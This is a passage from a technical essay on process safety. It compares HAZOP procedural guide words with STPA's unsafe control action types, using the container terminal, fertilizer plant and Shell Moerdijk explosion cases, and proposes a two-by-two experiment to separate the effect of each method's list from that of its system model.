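| Before, after | Commission | Wrong time or order | Good |
| Early, late | Commission | Wrong time or order | Good |
| Step not performed | Omission | Not provided | Good |
| Step performed wrong | Commission | Provided, wrong time or order, or wrong duration | Good but very broad |

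"More", "less", "as well as", "other than" and "reverse" all fall at least partly under "provided". This is the biggest difference in how the two lists divide up errors. A HAZOP team has separate prompts for opening the steam valve too far, opening a bypass as well, and opening the valve on the wrong reactor. An STPA analyst has one heading for all three and must think of the contexts. The subcategories in the *STPA Handbook* (too much or too little, and the wrong direction) restore some of the detail, but they don't include acting on the wrong object.

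The two methods are more evenly matched on timing once the team adds the four timing words, though STPA prompts more explicitly for duration. Palmer and Chung define "early" and "late" by the clock in their table, but in discussing future work they use the same words for an action that lasts a shorter or longer time than intended. Their example is an operator filling a reactor to 10% instead of 30%, which a human team would probably call "less".

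Both lists can be roughly divided into omissions and commissions. STPA's "not provided" is an omission, and its other types are mostly commissions. The boundary between the two differs slightly, though. In the argument for STPA's completeness, a late command is a temporary omission. In the HAZOP list, opening only one of two vent valves is an omission, but opening one valve halfway is a commission. These differences matter little in practice to a team, which needs to notice the half-open valve whatever it calls the error, but they do matter to anyone comparing the number of findings in each category.

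### Where the translation is awkward

**Wrong device.** Suppose the operator opens the feed valve of reactor B, next door, instead of reactor A's. Reactor A now gets steam without feed, and reactor B gets feed that nobody expects. Bridges and Al-Zahrani note that an "other than" error always implies a "skip" as well. Their example comes from the HAZOP that followed the Phillips 66 explosion, where the team identified one reason an operator might skip a step as going to the wrong panel and resetting the wrong switch. In STPA, the errors at reactors A and B would be two unsafe control actions, each with its own context. Writing them separately makes it harder to forget one of the reactors. But the analyst has to think of reactor B first, and the phrase "the wrong device" is a better prompt for that than a table of commands for reactor A, which contains no reminder of it.

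**Amount and speed.** The guide word "more" covers both opening the steam valve too far and opening it too fast, so a team that finds the first error may consider the row finished. Opening the valve halfway instead of a quarter of the way is likely to overheat the reactor. Opening it to the correct quarter in only a few seconds may damage the pipes through sudden shock. A mechanical stop on the valve would prevent the first error but not the second.

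Speed has no natural place in STPA either. An analyst could treat the rate of opening as a setting and record "too much" under "provided", or say that a ten-minute action ended too soon and record it under wrong duration. The guide words "quicker" and "slower" are clearer than both of these options.

Speed errors can be serious. Bridges and Al-Zahrani describe a 2019 study of an ethylene plant in Saudi Arabia, where operators had to warm certain reactors by only 1 °C every five minutes during start-up. They did this by hand, changing the set points while watching for temperature spikes. The study team found no adequate safeguard against a runaway reaction that could burst the reactor and kill several people, and recommended an automatic protection system.

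Limiting "out of sequence" to steps done too early leaves out less than half of the possible errors, because any wrong order contains at least one step that comes too early relative to another. For example, if the operator should open the feed valve first but opens it after the steam valve, then the operator has opened the steam valve too early. A team that considers "too early" for every step can therefore find every wrong order, at least in principle.

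The definition leaves out delays that don't change the order of steps. The operator might open the outlet valve last, as written, but so late that the reactor has already overfilled. A team could find this by treating the delay as a temporary "skip", though "late" leads there more directly. STPA's third type covers both order and delay.

A team can apply "skip" only to a step that is written in the procedure. To find missing steps, the team asks what should have come before each written step. According to Bridges and Al-Zahrani, teams began to ask about missing steps in the early 1990s. Bridges and Al-Zahrani's examples include a procedure with no instruction to open a pump's discharge valve before starting the pump.

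STPA analysts take their commands from the control structure, which may not match the procedure. If their diagram includes the drain valve, they will consider the command "close drain valve" and ask what happens when nobody provides it. If they copied their commands from the six written steps, they will miss the drain valve, because the procedure omits it. They will also miss the bypass that the operator opens to save time, unless their diagram includes it. The HAZOP guide word "as well as" at least prompts a team to imagine an extra action, whereas STPA's "provided" applies only to commands already on the list.

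### Prompts that a team can drop

Six steps and eight guide words give 48 combinations, and six commands and four types give 24. Some of these make no sense, and the definitions themselves rule out a good number:

- "Part of" usually applies only to a step with two or more actions. The vent valves are the only case in the start-up, so five combinations go.
- "More" and "less" do not apply to things that are simply on or off, or open or closed. Only the steam valve at step 4 has a setting, so ten combinations go.
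- The first step cannot come too early in the sequence, which removes one.

That leaves 32 combinations for HAZOP. Removing the five cells marked "N/A" leaves 19 for STPA. The gap is smaller than it first looked, and some of the remaining prompts cover more than others. "Provided" for the steam valve covers every context in which opening it could be dangerous, so that one cell could take an analyst longer than several guide words.

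Safety Solutions suggests further cuts. The "reverse" of opening a valve is closing it, but the valve is already closed. In the start-up, "reverse" has a clear meaning only for step 5, where the steam valve is a quarter open and the operator could open it further. Using both "before" and "after" produces equivalent pairs, such as step 3 after step 4 and step 4 before step 3, and the team needs to discuss only one of each pair. "Too late" is often harmless, because a delay in filling a tank usually means only that nothing happens for a while. Safety Solutions adds that this holds only if the situation is really static. The start-up is static until the operator opens the feed valve. After that the level keeps rising, so delays matter.

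"Other than" needs a different sort of limit, because an operator could in theory do anything instead of the right action. The consultancy advises teams to consider only what someone could reasonably confuse with the intended action. An operator who is meant to start the standby pump might start the duty pump, but is unlikely to isolate a filter.

Both consultancies also tell teams not to apply guide words to steps that begin with "check" or "verify". A check is a safeguard against an error in some other step, and the team will record it when it analyses that step. This saves a lot of time, but a team studying the heater at Catlettsburg would never ask what happens if the operators skip the firebox check. It would list the check as a safeguard, and would have to remember to ask there whether a tired crew would really do it. STPA analysts also set checks aside when they look for unsafe control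 actions, because a check provides feedback and does not change the process. They return to checks in the loss scenarios, when they ask why the controller's process model might be wrong.

### What the extra words cost

Bridges and Al-Zahrani report that the Phillips HAZOP team applied seven guide words to about 700 steps in two and a half 40-hour weeks of meetings. That is about 4,900 combinations in 100 hours, or 49 an hour. Safety Solutions expects a HAZOP of continuous equipment to cover perhaps 50 to 75 rows in a day. The Phillips team must have dismissed most combinations within seconds.

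Bridges and Al-Zahrani estimate that using the two questions for many of the tasks would have reduced the meetings to less than two weeks, "with little or no loss of thoroughness". They mean this as an argument for the shorter list, but it also suggests that the longer one adds fairly little time. Even with far fewer prompts on those tasks, the team would have saved only a little over a fifth of its time, probably because most of the meeting went on discussing errors that mattered, which the team would have had to discuss under either list. The estimate comes from people who favour the method, and Bridges led the original study. Nobody repeated the analysis with two questions to see what it would miss.

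The Saudi study is some evidence that the short list can work. The team used the two questions for its most hazardous procedures, and the reactor warm-up was among its findings. But Bridges's consultancy ran that study too, and the team already knew the hazards well because it had spent 14 days on the same plant's equipment before reaching the procedures. A team that started with the procedures might have needed more prompting.

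The other published figures don't help to choose between long and short lists, because they compare the study of procedures with the study of equipment. *Business Case for PHA of Procedures*, an American Institute of Chemical Engineers abstract that presents the consultancy's case, puts the share of risk-reduction opportunities that teams find by analysing procedures at 50% to 85%. In the Saudi study, by the consultancy's count, procedures accounted for 42 recommendations, or 36% of the total. Those recommendations were well worth five days of meetings, but their share is below the abstract's range.

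Bridges and Al-Zahrani reserve the full list for procedures where a mistake could have extreme consequences. They use the two questions for less dangerous work. For simple tasks they drop guide words, and the team reads the whole procedure and asks which mistakes would lead to the consequences it is worried about. They say teams now use the full list infrequently.

This advice makes sense for an experienced leader, who will think of the wrong valve or the forgotten bypass without a guide word as a prompt. A new leader needs the full list more, but Bridges and Al-Zahrani find that newly trained leaders also tend to overwork the analysis. Safety Solutions warns that people who work through every row get tired and bored, and then stop finding hazards.

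## A container terminal and a fertilizer plant: two experiments that applied both methods

Most of the procedural guide words translate into one of STPA's four types, though a few fit badly. Two experiments tested whether people using the two methods find the same hazards in practice, and the results differed. Finnish researchers analysing driverless machines in a container terminal found mostly the same hazards with HAZOP and STPA. At a fertilizer plant, a large HAZOP team missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire, while a smaller STPA team found it.

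### Driverless carriers in a container terminal

Smaller ports can't afford a separate area for automated machines, as large ports can, so their machines would have to share the roads with trucks, manually driven machines, cyclists and people on foot. *Hazard Analysis of an Autonomous Container Handling System* (Heikkilä, Malm and colleagues, 2023) analyses a concept for this kind of mixed traffic, in which a fleet of autonomous shuttle carriers moves containers between loading areas. A central control system sends each carrier its route one stretch at a time, along with any conditions that apply there, and a separate system controls who can enter the terminal.

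Three researchers carried out the STPA and two carried out the HAZOP. Both HAZOP analysts had used the method for several years. The STPA team had years of experience with older methods, but only one member, who led the analysis, had used STPA before. The teams first agreed on the boundaries of the system and the level of detail, and they exchanged some ideas while doing so. They then worked separately and took about the same amount of time.

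The two teams found mostly similar scenarios, which Heikkilä and colleagues attribute mainly to the similarity of the two lists. Many of the hazards specific to autonomous machines involve commands that come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, and both lists cover these well. In a hypothetical case, the control system clears a carrier to enter a stretch of road before another machine has left it. A HAZOP team would find this under "early" or "before", and an STPA team under "wrong time or order".

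HAZOP teams can also add their own guide words, as long as they choose them before the analysis starts. The researchers thought that special guide words might suit autonomous machines better than STPA's fixed list does, but they didn't come up with any.

They did find three differences between the methods:

- **Context.** An STPA scenario always includes the conditions in which a command is unsafe, which encourages analysts to think about matters such as the weather. HAZOP puts less emphasis on this.
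- **Feedback.** STPA analysts consider whether the controller can tell that a machine carried out its command. A HAZOP team may overlook this because it concentrates on deviations.
- **Functions that cause harm while working as intended.** Suppose a carrier brakes hard whenever it detects a person nearby, as its designers intended, and the truck behind runs into it. The carrier has not deviated from the design intent, so the guide words give a HAZOP team no particular reason to consider the collision.

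The four types explain only part of this. "Provided" leads analysts to ask when a correctly executed command is dangerous, such as when an operator opens a reactor's steam valve on schedule but no feed is flowing. The question about feedback comes from the control loop, so analysts could ask it with any list.

HAZOP may also be better at finding bad designs than Heikkilä and colleagues suggest. They write that the method is based on the assumption that a system's intended functions do not cause accidents, but in Crawley's example, a HAZOP team concluded that the procedure it was reviewing was dangerous as written.

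The evidence for the similarities and differences is fairly weak. The researchers compared the methods on seven points, including the expertise they require and the quality of their documentation, and relied on the participants' experience instead of counts. They also examined individual hazards to judge whether the other method would probably have missed them. But they published neither the hazards nor the number in each group, and they don't connect any of the three differences to a hazard that only one team found. The article has five authors and the two teams together had five members, so the authors were probably assessing their own work.

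### A hydrogen fire at a fertilizer plant

Leveson calls a 2022 study by Jamal and colleagues the "most scientific and useful" comparison of STPA with HAZOP. The figures below come from her summary of the study, as does the claim that neither team knew about the plant's flaws in advance.

The study covered the fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system. Such plants make hydrogen and combine it with nitrogen to produce ammonia, and leftover carbon dioxide would damage the catalyst. After the main removal stage, a reactor called a methanator turns the remaining traces into methane.

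A HAZOP team analysed the system before the plant went into operation. The team included many specialists who knew the design in detail, and its leaders had decades of experience. The team also used a technique similar to layer of protection analysis, in which engineers check whether each hazard has enough independent safeguards. Independent reviewers then looked for gaps in the results. The team recommended 436 actions, many of them about interlocks, alarms and procedures.

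The plant later had a hydrogen fire. One contributing factor was the lack of a safety requirement to cut off the seal gas supply when the methanator trips (shuts down automatically). Seal gas normally keeps process fluids from leaking out around a rotating shaft. The HAZOP team had not noticed that the design lacked this cutoff. Leveson does not explain how the continuing supply of seal gas contributed to the fire.

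After the fire, a second team applied STPA to the same system. Like the HAZOP team, it included people with more than ten years' experience of their method. The STPA team knew the plant less well but could ask questions during the analysis. The answers drew only on material from before the plant went into operation.

The STPA team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team and had less than half the time. If "time" means hours of meetings, STPA took less than a quarter of the person-hours. Even so, only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that followed it.

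Both teams found physical problems, such as a valve that might fail or become blocked. But Leveson lists 11 kinds of problem that the HAZOP team did not adequately consider. They include:

- safety functions that the designers had left out;
- feedback that controllers needed but did not get;
- an automatic trip that works in almost every situation except one;
- conflicting commands, such as an automatic trip downstream at the same moment that a person orders a valve to open;
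- gaps in procedures or training.

Several of these concern how controllers interact with each other or with their feedback. STPA analysts can see these relationships in the control structure. Thomas (2020) points out in *A Systems Approach to Safety using STAMP/STPA* that HAZOP teams often work from a diagram of pipes and instruments, which emphasises physical flows.

The difference in diagrams may explain why the HAZOP team missed the seal gas. A seal gas line is meant to supply gas, so a team studying the line would naturally ask about "no flow". If the designers never specified a cutoff, gas that keeps flowing after a trip does not deviate from the design intent.

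An STPA team that listed "close seal gas valve" as a command would ask what happens when the controller does not provide it, for example when the methanator has just tripped. A HAZOP team could find the same flaw by applying the procedural guide word "missing" to a written procedure for shutting down the methanator. Whether the team uses STPA's four types or HAZOP's guide words, someone has to think about the valve and the methanator together, and a diagram of what controls each of them would help.

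HAZOP teams can also miss hazards because of conventions unrelated to guide words. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) published an account of another fire, at an ammonia plant, in which oil vapour that probably contained hydrogen ignited in an oil tank. A nitrogen compressor lacked an automatic trip, and the end lid was leaking. According to the account, a HAZOP would have been very unlikely to identify this scenario, because teams don't usually consider "double jeopardy", or two independent faults at once. A team could consider such combinations using the same guide words.

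### Why the results differ

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The container teams agreed mainly about the timing and order of commands, which both lists cover explicitly, while the fertilizer teams disagreed mainly about missing functions, missing feedback and automation that was unsafe as designed. Heikkilä and colleagues noticed the same weaknesses in HAZOP but thought them less important. But the studies differed in other ways that could have affected their results.

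Leveson's complaint that published comparisons often set HAZOP experts against STPA beginners fits the container study quite well. The two people who applied STPA there had years of experience with older methods but none with STPA, so they might well have used the four types as if they were guide words and found what a HAZOP team would find. Both teams in the fertilizer study were expert, which could explain why STPA revealed more there.

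Results from beginners are still useful, because a company that adopts STPA will usually start with beginners. Heikkilä and colleagues found that STPA requires a much deeper understanding of the method than HAZOP does. Members of a HAZOP team need to know only the system and the idea of a deviation, and an experienced leader can guide them through the rest. STPA participants have to understand terms such as "loss scenario" and the basics of feedback control before they can record their findings correctly.

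The order of the fertilizer analyses gave STPA a large advantage. Before the STPA began, the plant had suffered an incident that its HAZOP had failed to identify, so HAZOP was already known to have missed that flaw.

The order in which the two methods are applied can greatly affect how they compare. Suppose a design has 100 flaws, each method finds 90% of them, and a flaw that one method misses is no harder than any other for the second to find. A HAZOP team finds 90 flaws, which engineers correct, and one of the remaining ten causes a fire. Researchers then bring in an STPA team, which on average finds nine of those ten. HAZOP scores zero on the same ten flaws, although the methods are equally good. If STPA had come first, the scores would have been reversed.

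A second HAZOP by a new team would have been a good control. Without it, nobody can tell how much of the STPA team's success came from STPA and how much from taking a second look. The second HAZOP would probably have found fewer of the remaining flaws than calculated here, because HAZOP teams presumably share some blind spots.

The order does not explain everything. The HAZOP team's misses that Leveson lists are mostly about automation and the people who work with it. If the team had just been unlucky, its misses would probably include as many physical faults as missing signals and conflicting commands. This suggests a real weakness in how the team studied control, though Leveson gives no counts for each kind of miss.

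The HAZOP was done before the fire, so its team couldn't have known about it. The STPA was done afterward, so its team had to be kept from learning about the fire, and Leveson reports that its members knew nothing of it. But people who are asked to re-examine one system in a working plant may suspect that something went wrong there. The people who answered their questions may also have known about the fire and, even if they relied only on old documents, could have given fuller answers about the seal gas than about anything else. Nothing in Leveson's summary suggests that this happened, but a stricter test would use someone who did not know about the fire to answer the questions.

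The container teams worked at the same research institute, VTT, and discussed the system before they began. They needed to agree on what they were analysing, but the discussion may have made their findings more alike. The fertilizer teams worked independently.

**Interest in the outcome.** Leveson developed STPA. Thomas, her co-author on the handbook, appears to have co-written the fertilizer study, though her reference list scrambles the names. The VTT researchers had no obvious stake in either method. If anything, they had a longer history with HAZOP, which they chose partly because of its past success with heavy mobile machinery. One of the works they cite for that success is the dissertation of Risto Tiusanen, who co-wrote their paper.

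An author's interest matters here, although it does not make a result wrong, because someone had to judge whether an STPA finding "anticipated" the fire, and that judgement could be generous. A finding that a valve might stay open in some circumstances is much less impressive than a finding about the seal gas valve and the methanator trip specifically. Leveson does not quote the STPA team's wording.

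It's also difficult to find STPA experts who are indifferent to the method. HAZOP has been in use for 60 years, and many engineers practise it without caring much about its reputation. In 2022 probably few people had ten years' experience of STPA, and many of them would have worked with its developers. A study that uses STPA experts to address Leveson's complaint about skill is therefore more likely to involve people with a stake in the result.

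Both experiments also had only one team for each method. Even two HAZOP teams studying the same plant would not produce identical results, and neither experiment measured how much such teams differ. The container teams could therefore have agreed by chance, and the fertilizer teams could have disagreed because one happened to include a person who thought of the valve.

### Does STPA find everything that HAZOP finds?

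Leveson and Thomas claim in their handbook that STPA has always found every scenario that older methods such as HAZOP found, as well as many others, and that it uses fewer resources. Heikkilä and colleagues point out that the handbook gives no direct references for either claim.

To test the claim about H and S, researchers would have to check every HAZOP finding against the STPA results. A single HAZOP finding without a match would be a counterexample. Additional STPA findings do not show whether STPA missed any of HAZOP's.

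The fertilizer study is good evidence that STPA found problems HAZOP missed, and some evidence of overlap, since both teams found problems such as blocked valves. But Leveson does not report how many of the 436 HAZOP actions matched STPA findings, and she mentions no hazard that only the HAZOP team found. There may have been none, or the researchers may have concentrated on what HAZOP missed. It would be surprising if a small STPA team that was less familiar with the plant had found every problem behind the 436 actions in less than half the time.

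The comparison also depends on which version of the design each team analyzed. Leveson writes that both teams used general information from before the plant went into operation. If the STPA team's version already included corrections from the HAZOP, the team could not have found the flaws that had been corrected, and missing them would not count against STPA.

The container study is also inconclusive. Heikkilä and colleagues write that the scenarios were "mostly similar", but they don't say which team, if either, found scenarios that the other missed. They conclude that STPA complements HAZOP and might even replace it, but that this needs more research. However, most of the advantages they list for HAZOP are practical and don't involve finding hazards that STPA would miss. HAZOP has an international standard and plenty of software, and newcomers find it easy to follow.

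Deviations without serious consequences seem likely to appear only in a HAZOP. HAZOP teams record them, while STPA analysts normally look only for what could lead to the losses they defined at the start. A fault that wastes some steam might therefore appear on the HAZOP worksheet but not in the STPA. Leveson and Thomas could fairly reply that STPA analysts can define lost production as a loss, and would then look for its causes. In that case, the superset claim depends on how the analysts set up their study, so it does not hold for every STPA.

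Leveson is more cautious in 2026, writing that STPA may benefit from additions for the process industry. This suggests that its users could still learn from chemical engineers. She also writes that researchers still need to compare its cost with that of HAZOP. The two experiments gave different results here, as the container teams took similar amounts of time and the fertilizer study favoured STPA by a wide margin. Experience could account for much of the difference, since one team was mostly learning STPA and the other had used it for years.

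Her complaint about inexperienced teams is reasonable, but STPA's defenders could use it to dismiss any counterexample to the superset claim. Whenever an STPA team misses something that a HAZOP team found, they can say the STPA team was not good enough. HAZOP's defenders can say the same about a HAZOP team. To avoid this, researchers would need to decide what counts as a competent team before they see the results. For example, they could ask each team to analyse a small practice system and have experts in its method check the work.

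### Two comparisons of whole methods

Both experiments compared whole methods, which is their main limitation. The STPA teams had the four types, but also a control structure, a list of hazards, a fixed way of wording their findings and a separate step for loss scenarios. The HAZOP teams had guide words and a design intent. Any of these, or the people involved, could have produced the results. Heikkilä and colleagues attribute the similar findings to the similarity between the four types and the guide words, which is plausible, but they did not vary either list to test this.

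Neither experiment is clearly a test of procedural HAZOP. The container HAZOP covered a system concept, and Heikkilä and colleagues mention no written procedures. It did identify delayed commands and commands in the wrong order, so it was closer to a study of actions than a HAZOP of pipes would have been. In the fertilizer study, some of the 436 actions concerned procedures, but a team can recommend a better procedure after studying a pipe, and Leveson doesn't say whether the team went through any procedure step by step. The HAZOP team might have found the gaps in procedures that it missed if it had applied "missing" and "skip" to each step.

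The fertilizer result is therefore a reason to doubt that a HAZOP of equipment is enough for a highly automated plant. It is much weaker evidence on whether STPA's four types are better prompts than the procedural guide words.

### A test that would separate the list from the system model

Researchers could separate the effect of the list from that of the system model with a two-by-two test. Each team would use one of the two lists and one of two descriptions of the same system, either a written procedure or a control structure. STPA analysts use a control structure instead of procedures or piping diagrams, as Grattan (2022) explains in *Using the STAMP Systems-Based Approach to Identify Hazards*.

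| | Written procedure | Control structure |
|---|---|---|
| **Guide words** | Procedural HAZOP | Guide words applied to each command |
| **Four types** | Four types applied to each step | STPA |

The lower left cell covers applying the four types of unsafe control action to the six steps of a reactor start-up. For the upper right cell, a team would take a command from the control structure, such as "close seal gas valve", and apply the guide words "skip", "more" and "other than" to it.

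Comparing the usual versions of the two methods gives results for only the top left and bottom right cells. The invented results below illustrate why two cells are not enough. Each is the average number of known flaws that teams in that cell find.

| | Guide words, procedure | Four types, procedure | Guide words, control structure | Four types, control structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result A | 8 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
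| Result B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 14 |

In both results, STPA finds 14 flaws and procedural HAZOP finds eight. A comparison of whole methods would therefore show the same difference of six, even though the reasons for it differ.

Researchers calculate the effect of the list by comparing the four types with the guide words under each description and averaging the differences. In Result A, analysts find one more flaw with the four types than with the guide words, whether they use the procedure (9 − 8) or the control structure (14 − 13), so the effect of the list is one. The effect of the control structure is the average of 13 − 8 and 14 − 9, which is five. A HAZOP team could get most of the benefit of STPA by drawing a control structure and keeping its guide words.

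In Result B, using the four types instead of the guide words reveals no more flaws with the procedure (8 − 8) but five more with the control structure (14 − 9). On average, changing the list reveals 2.5 more flaws and changing to the control structure reveals 3.5 more, but these averages are misleading because of an interaction, meaning that neither change adds much without the other. A HAZOP team that drew a control structure but kept its guide words would find only one more flaw. To find the other five, it would also need to switch to the four types.

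The two lists would be redundant in practice if swapping one for the other made no difference under either description. To establish this, the researchers would have to compare which flaws each team found as well as how many, because two teams can each find ten flaws without finding the same ten. If teams using the guide words reliably found acts on the wrong object, and teams using the four types reliably found commands that last too long, the lists would be complementary even if the totals were equal.

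A fair version of the test would need some precautions:

- Researchers should assign people to teams at random, with several teams in each cell and equal training and time.
- Every team should get the same background description of the plant. Otherwise a team with the control structure might do better only because its diagram mentions a valve that the procedure leaves out.
- Every team should get the same list of hazards and stop once it has identified the dangerous actions. Otherwise the STPA teams would have an extra chance to find flaws when they write loss scenarios.
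- The known flaws should come from people who used neither method to find them, and the test should not rely on flaws that an earlier HAZOP missed.
- The people scoring the results should not know which list a team used. Someone would first have to rewrite the findings in plain language, because a phrase such as "not provided" would give the list away.

Experience would be a problem, because no one has spent ten years applying guide words to control structures. Researchers could train newcomers for all four cells, which would make the comparison of the two lists fair, but Leveson's complaint about beginners would then apply. They could then repeat the test with experienced analysts to see whether the pattern holds.

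They would also have to decide who draws the control structure. If researchers give every team the same finished diagram, the test measures only how well people use it. But Heikkilä and colleagues found that drawing the diagram was itself useful, because it revealed interactions and gaps in the design. They also found it very hard to judge whether a control structure was complete. Teams that draw their own would get that benefit, but some would leave out the command that matters.

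## The Shell Moerdijk explosion: when the procedure itself is wrong

An STPA analyst judges actions against the hazards, not against the intended steps, and can therefore call a step unsafe even when the operator follows it exactly. The explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, on 3 June 2014 is a good test of how much this matters. The operators made mistakes that evening, but their instructions also lacked important limits, and one of the main steps was dangerous even when done as written.

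### The start-up

Shell had shut down a unit of the plant to replace the catalyst in two reactors, a job done only once every three or four years. To prepare the new catalyst pellets, operators had to circulate ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid, through the reactors and warm them to 130 °C. The liquid had to trickle over all the pellets, and flowing nitrogen helped to spread it.

*Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, the Dutch Safety Board, 2015) reconstructs the evening largely from the plant's logs. The panel operator, who ran the unit from the control room, started the circulation at about 20:15 and the warming at 20:56. The flow of liquid to the second reactor then became unstable. At 21:28 the operators added more heat because the temperature seemed to be rising too slowly. The nitrogen flow was far too low to spread the liquid properly, so some pellets stayed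 dry.

At about 90 °C the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst, which nobody at the plant expected. The liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets, but the dry pellets became hot enough to start further reactions, which produced gas. The reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect these hot spots.

Gas normally left the unit through an outlet to the flare, which burns off waste gas. At 22:16 the liquid level in one vessel rose too high, and a protection system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare. By 22:26 the level had fallen far enough for the outlet to be reopened, but the operator never reopened it. At 22:48 the second reactor burst, and another vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed up to 800 metres away. Two workers nearby suffered bruises and burns.

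Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* re-examines these findings using CAST, an accident investigation method based on the same theory as STPA. She points out that none of the physical safety equipment failed until the pressure destroyed the vessels. The protection system closed the outlet as its designers intended.

### Five actions and the prompts that fit them

The table matches five actions or omissions from the start-up with the prompts that seem most likely to have raised them.

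| What happened | Guide word | Type of unsafe control action |
|---|---|---|
| Operators warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, as the procedure required | None for the step itself | Provided, when the liquid can react with the catalyst |
| Nitrogen flowed too slowly, and the instructions gave no figure for it | Missing, or "less" if the team knows the design figure | Provided (too little), when the pellets need wetting |
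| The reactors warmed too fast | More | Provided (too much) |
| Operators began warming before the unit was stable | Early | Wrong time or order |
| The protection system closed the gas outlet, and the operator did not reopen it | Skip, for the reopening only | Provided, for the closing; not provided, for the reopening |

STPA has little or no advantage in three of the rows, because both lists have prompts for warming too early, warming too fast and the outlet staying shut.

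Even so, a team may have a prompt that fits an error and still not see why the error matters. The designers had limited the warming to 30 °C per hour, partly to avoid damaging the pellets. A HAZOP team that applied "more" to this step might therefore have written "damaged catalyst" under consequences and moved on. An STPA analyst might not have recorded anything, because a damaged catalyst doesn't lead to an explosion or a release of chemicals unless something else is wrong.

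The gas outlet is a better example of what STPA adds. A written procedure lists what operators do, so a team going through it step by step could easily miss a valve that closes automatically. STPA treats the protection system as a controller, and "close gas outlet" is one of its commands. The analyst has to ask when closing the outlet would be dangerous, and an obvious answer is when gas is building up behind it. To Leveson, the conflict between keeping liquid out of the flare and letting gas escape looks like a predictable design flaw.

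But predicting the explosion from this would still have taken some knowledge of the chemistry. As far as anyone at the plant knew, the only gas entering the unit during warming was nitrogen, at 7 to 8 bar. The reactors normally ran at about 25 bar, so an analyst could reasonably have concluded that a closed outlet was safe. The Dutch Safety Board notes a less obvious effect. Once the pressure in the unit matched the nitrogen supply, the nitrogen stopped flowing and no longer provided some cooling in the dry parts of the reactors.

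The two accounts also differ on how the outlet should have been reopened. Leveson describes an automatic reset that worked once but not the second time, and she suggests examining the software. The Dutch Safety Board describes the reset as a manual action. The outlet first closed at 21:47, and the panel operator reopened it at 22:06. After the second closure, a reset was possible again almost 22 minutes before the explosion, but the operator did not perform one, and the Board could not find out why.

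This disagreement changes the unsafe control action, because a full statement of the action begins with the controller. Engineers who read "The software does not reset the outlet" would look for a programming error, while those who read "The operator does not reset the outlet" would ask whether anything on the screen made it clear that the outlet was still closed.

### Bad practice and bad instructions

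Leveson cites a statement by Shell that the operators had followed the start-up procedures correctly, and infers that the fault must have been in the procedures. That is mostly right, but the Dutch Safety Board also found departures from them. The team leader had not initialled every change. The operators did not carry out all the steps in the required order, and they filled one vessel past its 72% alarm level instead of to the instructed 50%. Guide words such as "out of sequence" and "more" suit errors like these well.

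The operators let nitrogen flow at about 240 kg per hour, roughly half the 475 kg per hour in the design. The work instructions gave no figure for the flow, because Shell did not regard it as critical and wanted operators to be free to adjust it. An operator could therefore have followed every instruction and still left the pellets dry.

The warming rate falls somewhere between the two. The instructions gave the target temperature but no rate, so the panel operator, the team leader and a process engineer agreed on 50 °C per hour. The reactors actually warmed at almost 70 °C per hour. Whether this counts as a deviation depends on which document or agreement defines the intention:

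- Measured against the written instructions, there was no deviation, because they set no limit.
- Measured against what the crew had agreed, the warming was about 20 °C per hour too fast.
- Measured against the design, it was more than twice as fast as it should have been.

A HAZOP team needs to establish what the designers intended before it can apply "more" or "less" with any precision. At Moerdijk, the written procedure did not reliably reflect that intent. Experienced operators had based the 2014 instructions largely on those from 2011, which were based on those from 2007, and had not used the design book because it was long and hard to follow. Shell had also lost some information while trying to shorten its work instructions.

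STPA partly avoids this problem. The analyst might write "the operator provides too much heat while some of the pellets are dry", and it would not matter who had chosen the rate. But the company still has to know whether the operators ignored a limit or never received one. Better supervision or an automatic control might help if they ignored it, but if they never received one, someone needs to correct the instructions. STPA analysts distinguish these cases later, in the loss scenarios, whereas HAZOP analysts do so immediately when they choose between "more" and "missing".

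Carelessness also does not explain all the operators' departures from the procedure. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever started up this unit after a catalyst change. The control system was set up for normal production, so they had to control the warming by hand, and their screens did not show how fast the temperature was rising. The Dutch Safety Board later found that the first opening of the steam valve had already supplied enough heat to warm the liquid at 30 °C per hour. The operators thought the warming was too slow and opened the valve further, so in STPA's terms they were acting on an incorrect process model.

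### The reply from HAZOP

Nobody at Moerdijk had used HAZOP on this procedure. When Shell designed the unit, it could choose from several safety study methods, including HAZOP, and it chose a Desk Safety Review. That review, carried out in 1997, did not cover the warming, which Shell considered harmless, although it did cover normal production and the step after the warming, in which hydrogen prepares the catalyst for use. The accident therefore shows the danger of not studying a start-up, as the heater explosion at Catlettsburg did, but it is little evidence of how well a procedural HAZOP would have worked.

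They could add that HAZOP has the guide word "missing" for incomplete procedures. If a team had applied it to "warm the reactors", someone who knew the design might well have said that the operators should first set the nitrogen flow and make sure the pellets were wet. Bridges and Al-Zahrani don't assume that written procedures are right. They call inaccurate or unclear procedures the most commonly cited root cause of accidents, and say that a procedure needs to be at least 95% accurate to help reduce human error.

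"Missing" has weaknesses as a test of a procedure. It directs attention to absent steps, but part of what was absent at Moerdijk was a limit on an existing step. A team could easily read "warm the reactors to 130 °C", decide that no step was missing before it, and not notice that it had no maximum heating rate. The guide word "more" would help, because nobody can say how fast is too fast without a limit. The *Moerdijk incident summary* from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) recommends that procedures identify the safety-critical steps and any limits on important variables.

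Copying the design figure for nitrogen into the instructions would not have been enough. After the accident, Shell calculated that wetting the pellets properly took about 1,700 kg of nitrogen per hour, more than three times the design figure of 475 kg. A HAZOP team that noticed the missing figure and added it to the instructions would have improved them, but "less than 475" would then have become the deviation, and a flow of 475 would have looked safe. An STPA analyst would have asked a better question, how much nitrogen was too little to wet the pellets, but most analysts would probably have taken the answer from the design book.

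A good HAZOP team would also question the intention behind a step, and might have asked why Shell was using ethylbenzene at all. In correspondence with Shell in 2010 and 2013, the catalyst's manufacturer had recommended, as its general method, preparing the catalyst in gas instead of liquid, though it did not explicitly rule out other methods. Someone from the manufacturer, if present, could have raised this in answer to the question. But no guide word would have prompted the team to ask it, because the team uses guide words to find ways operators might depart from a step, not to decide whether they should perform it. An STPA analyst considers whether providing a command could itself be unsafe, and does so for every command.

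### What the plant believed about ethylbenzene

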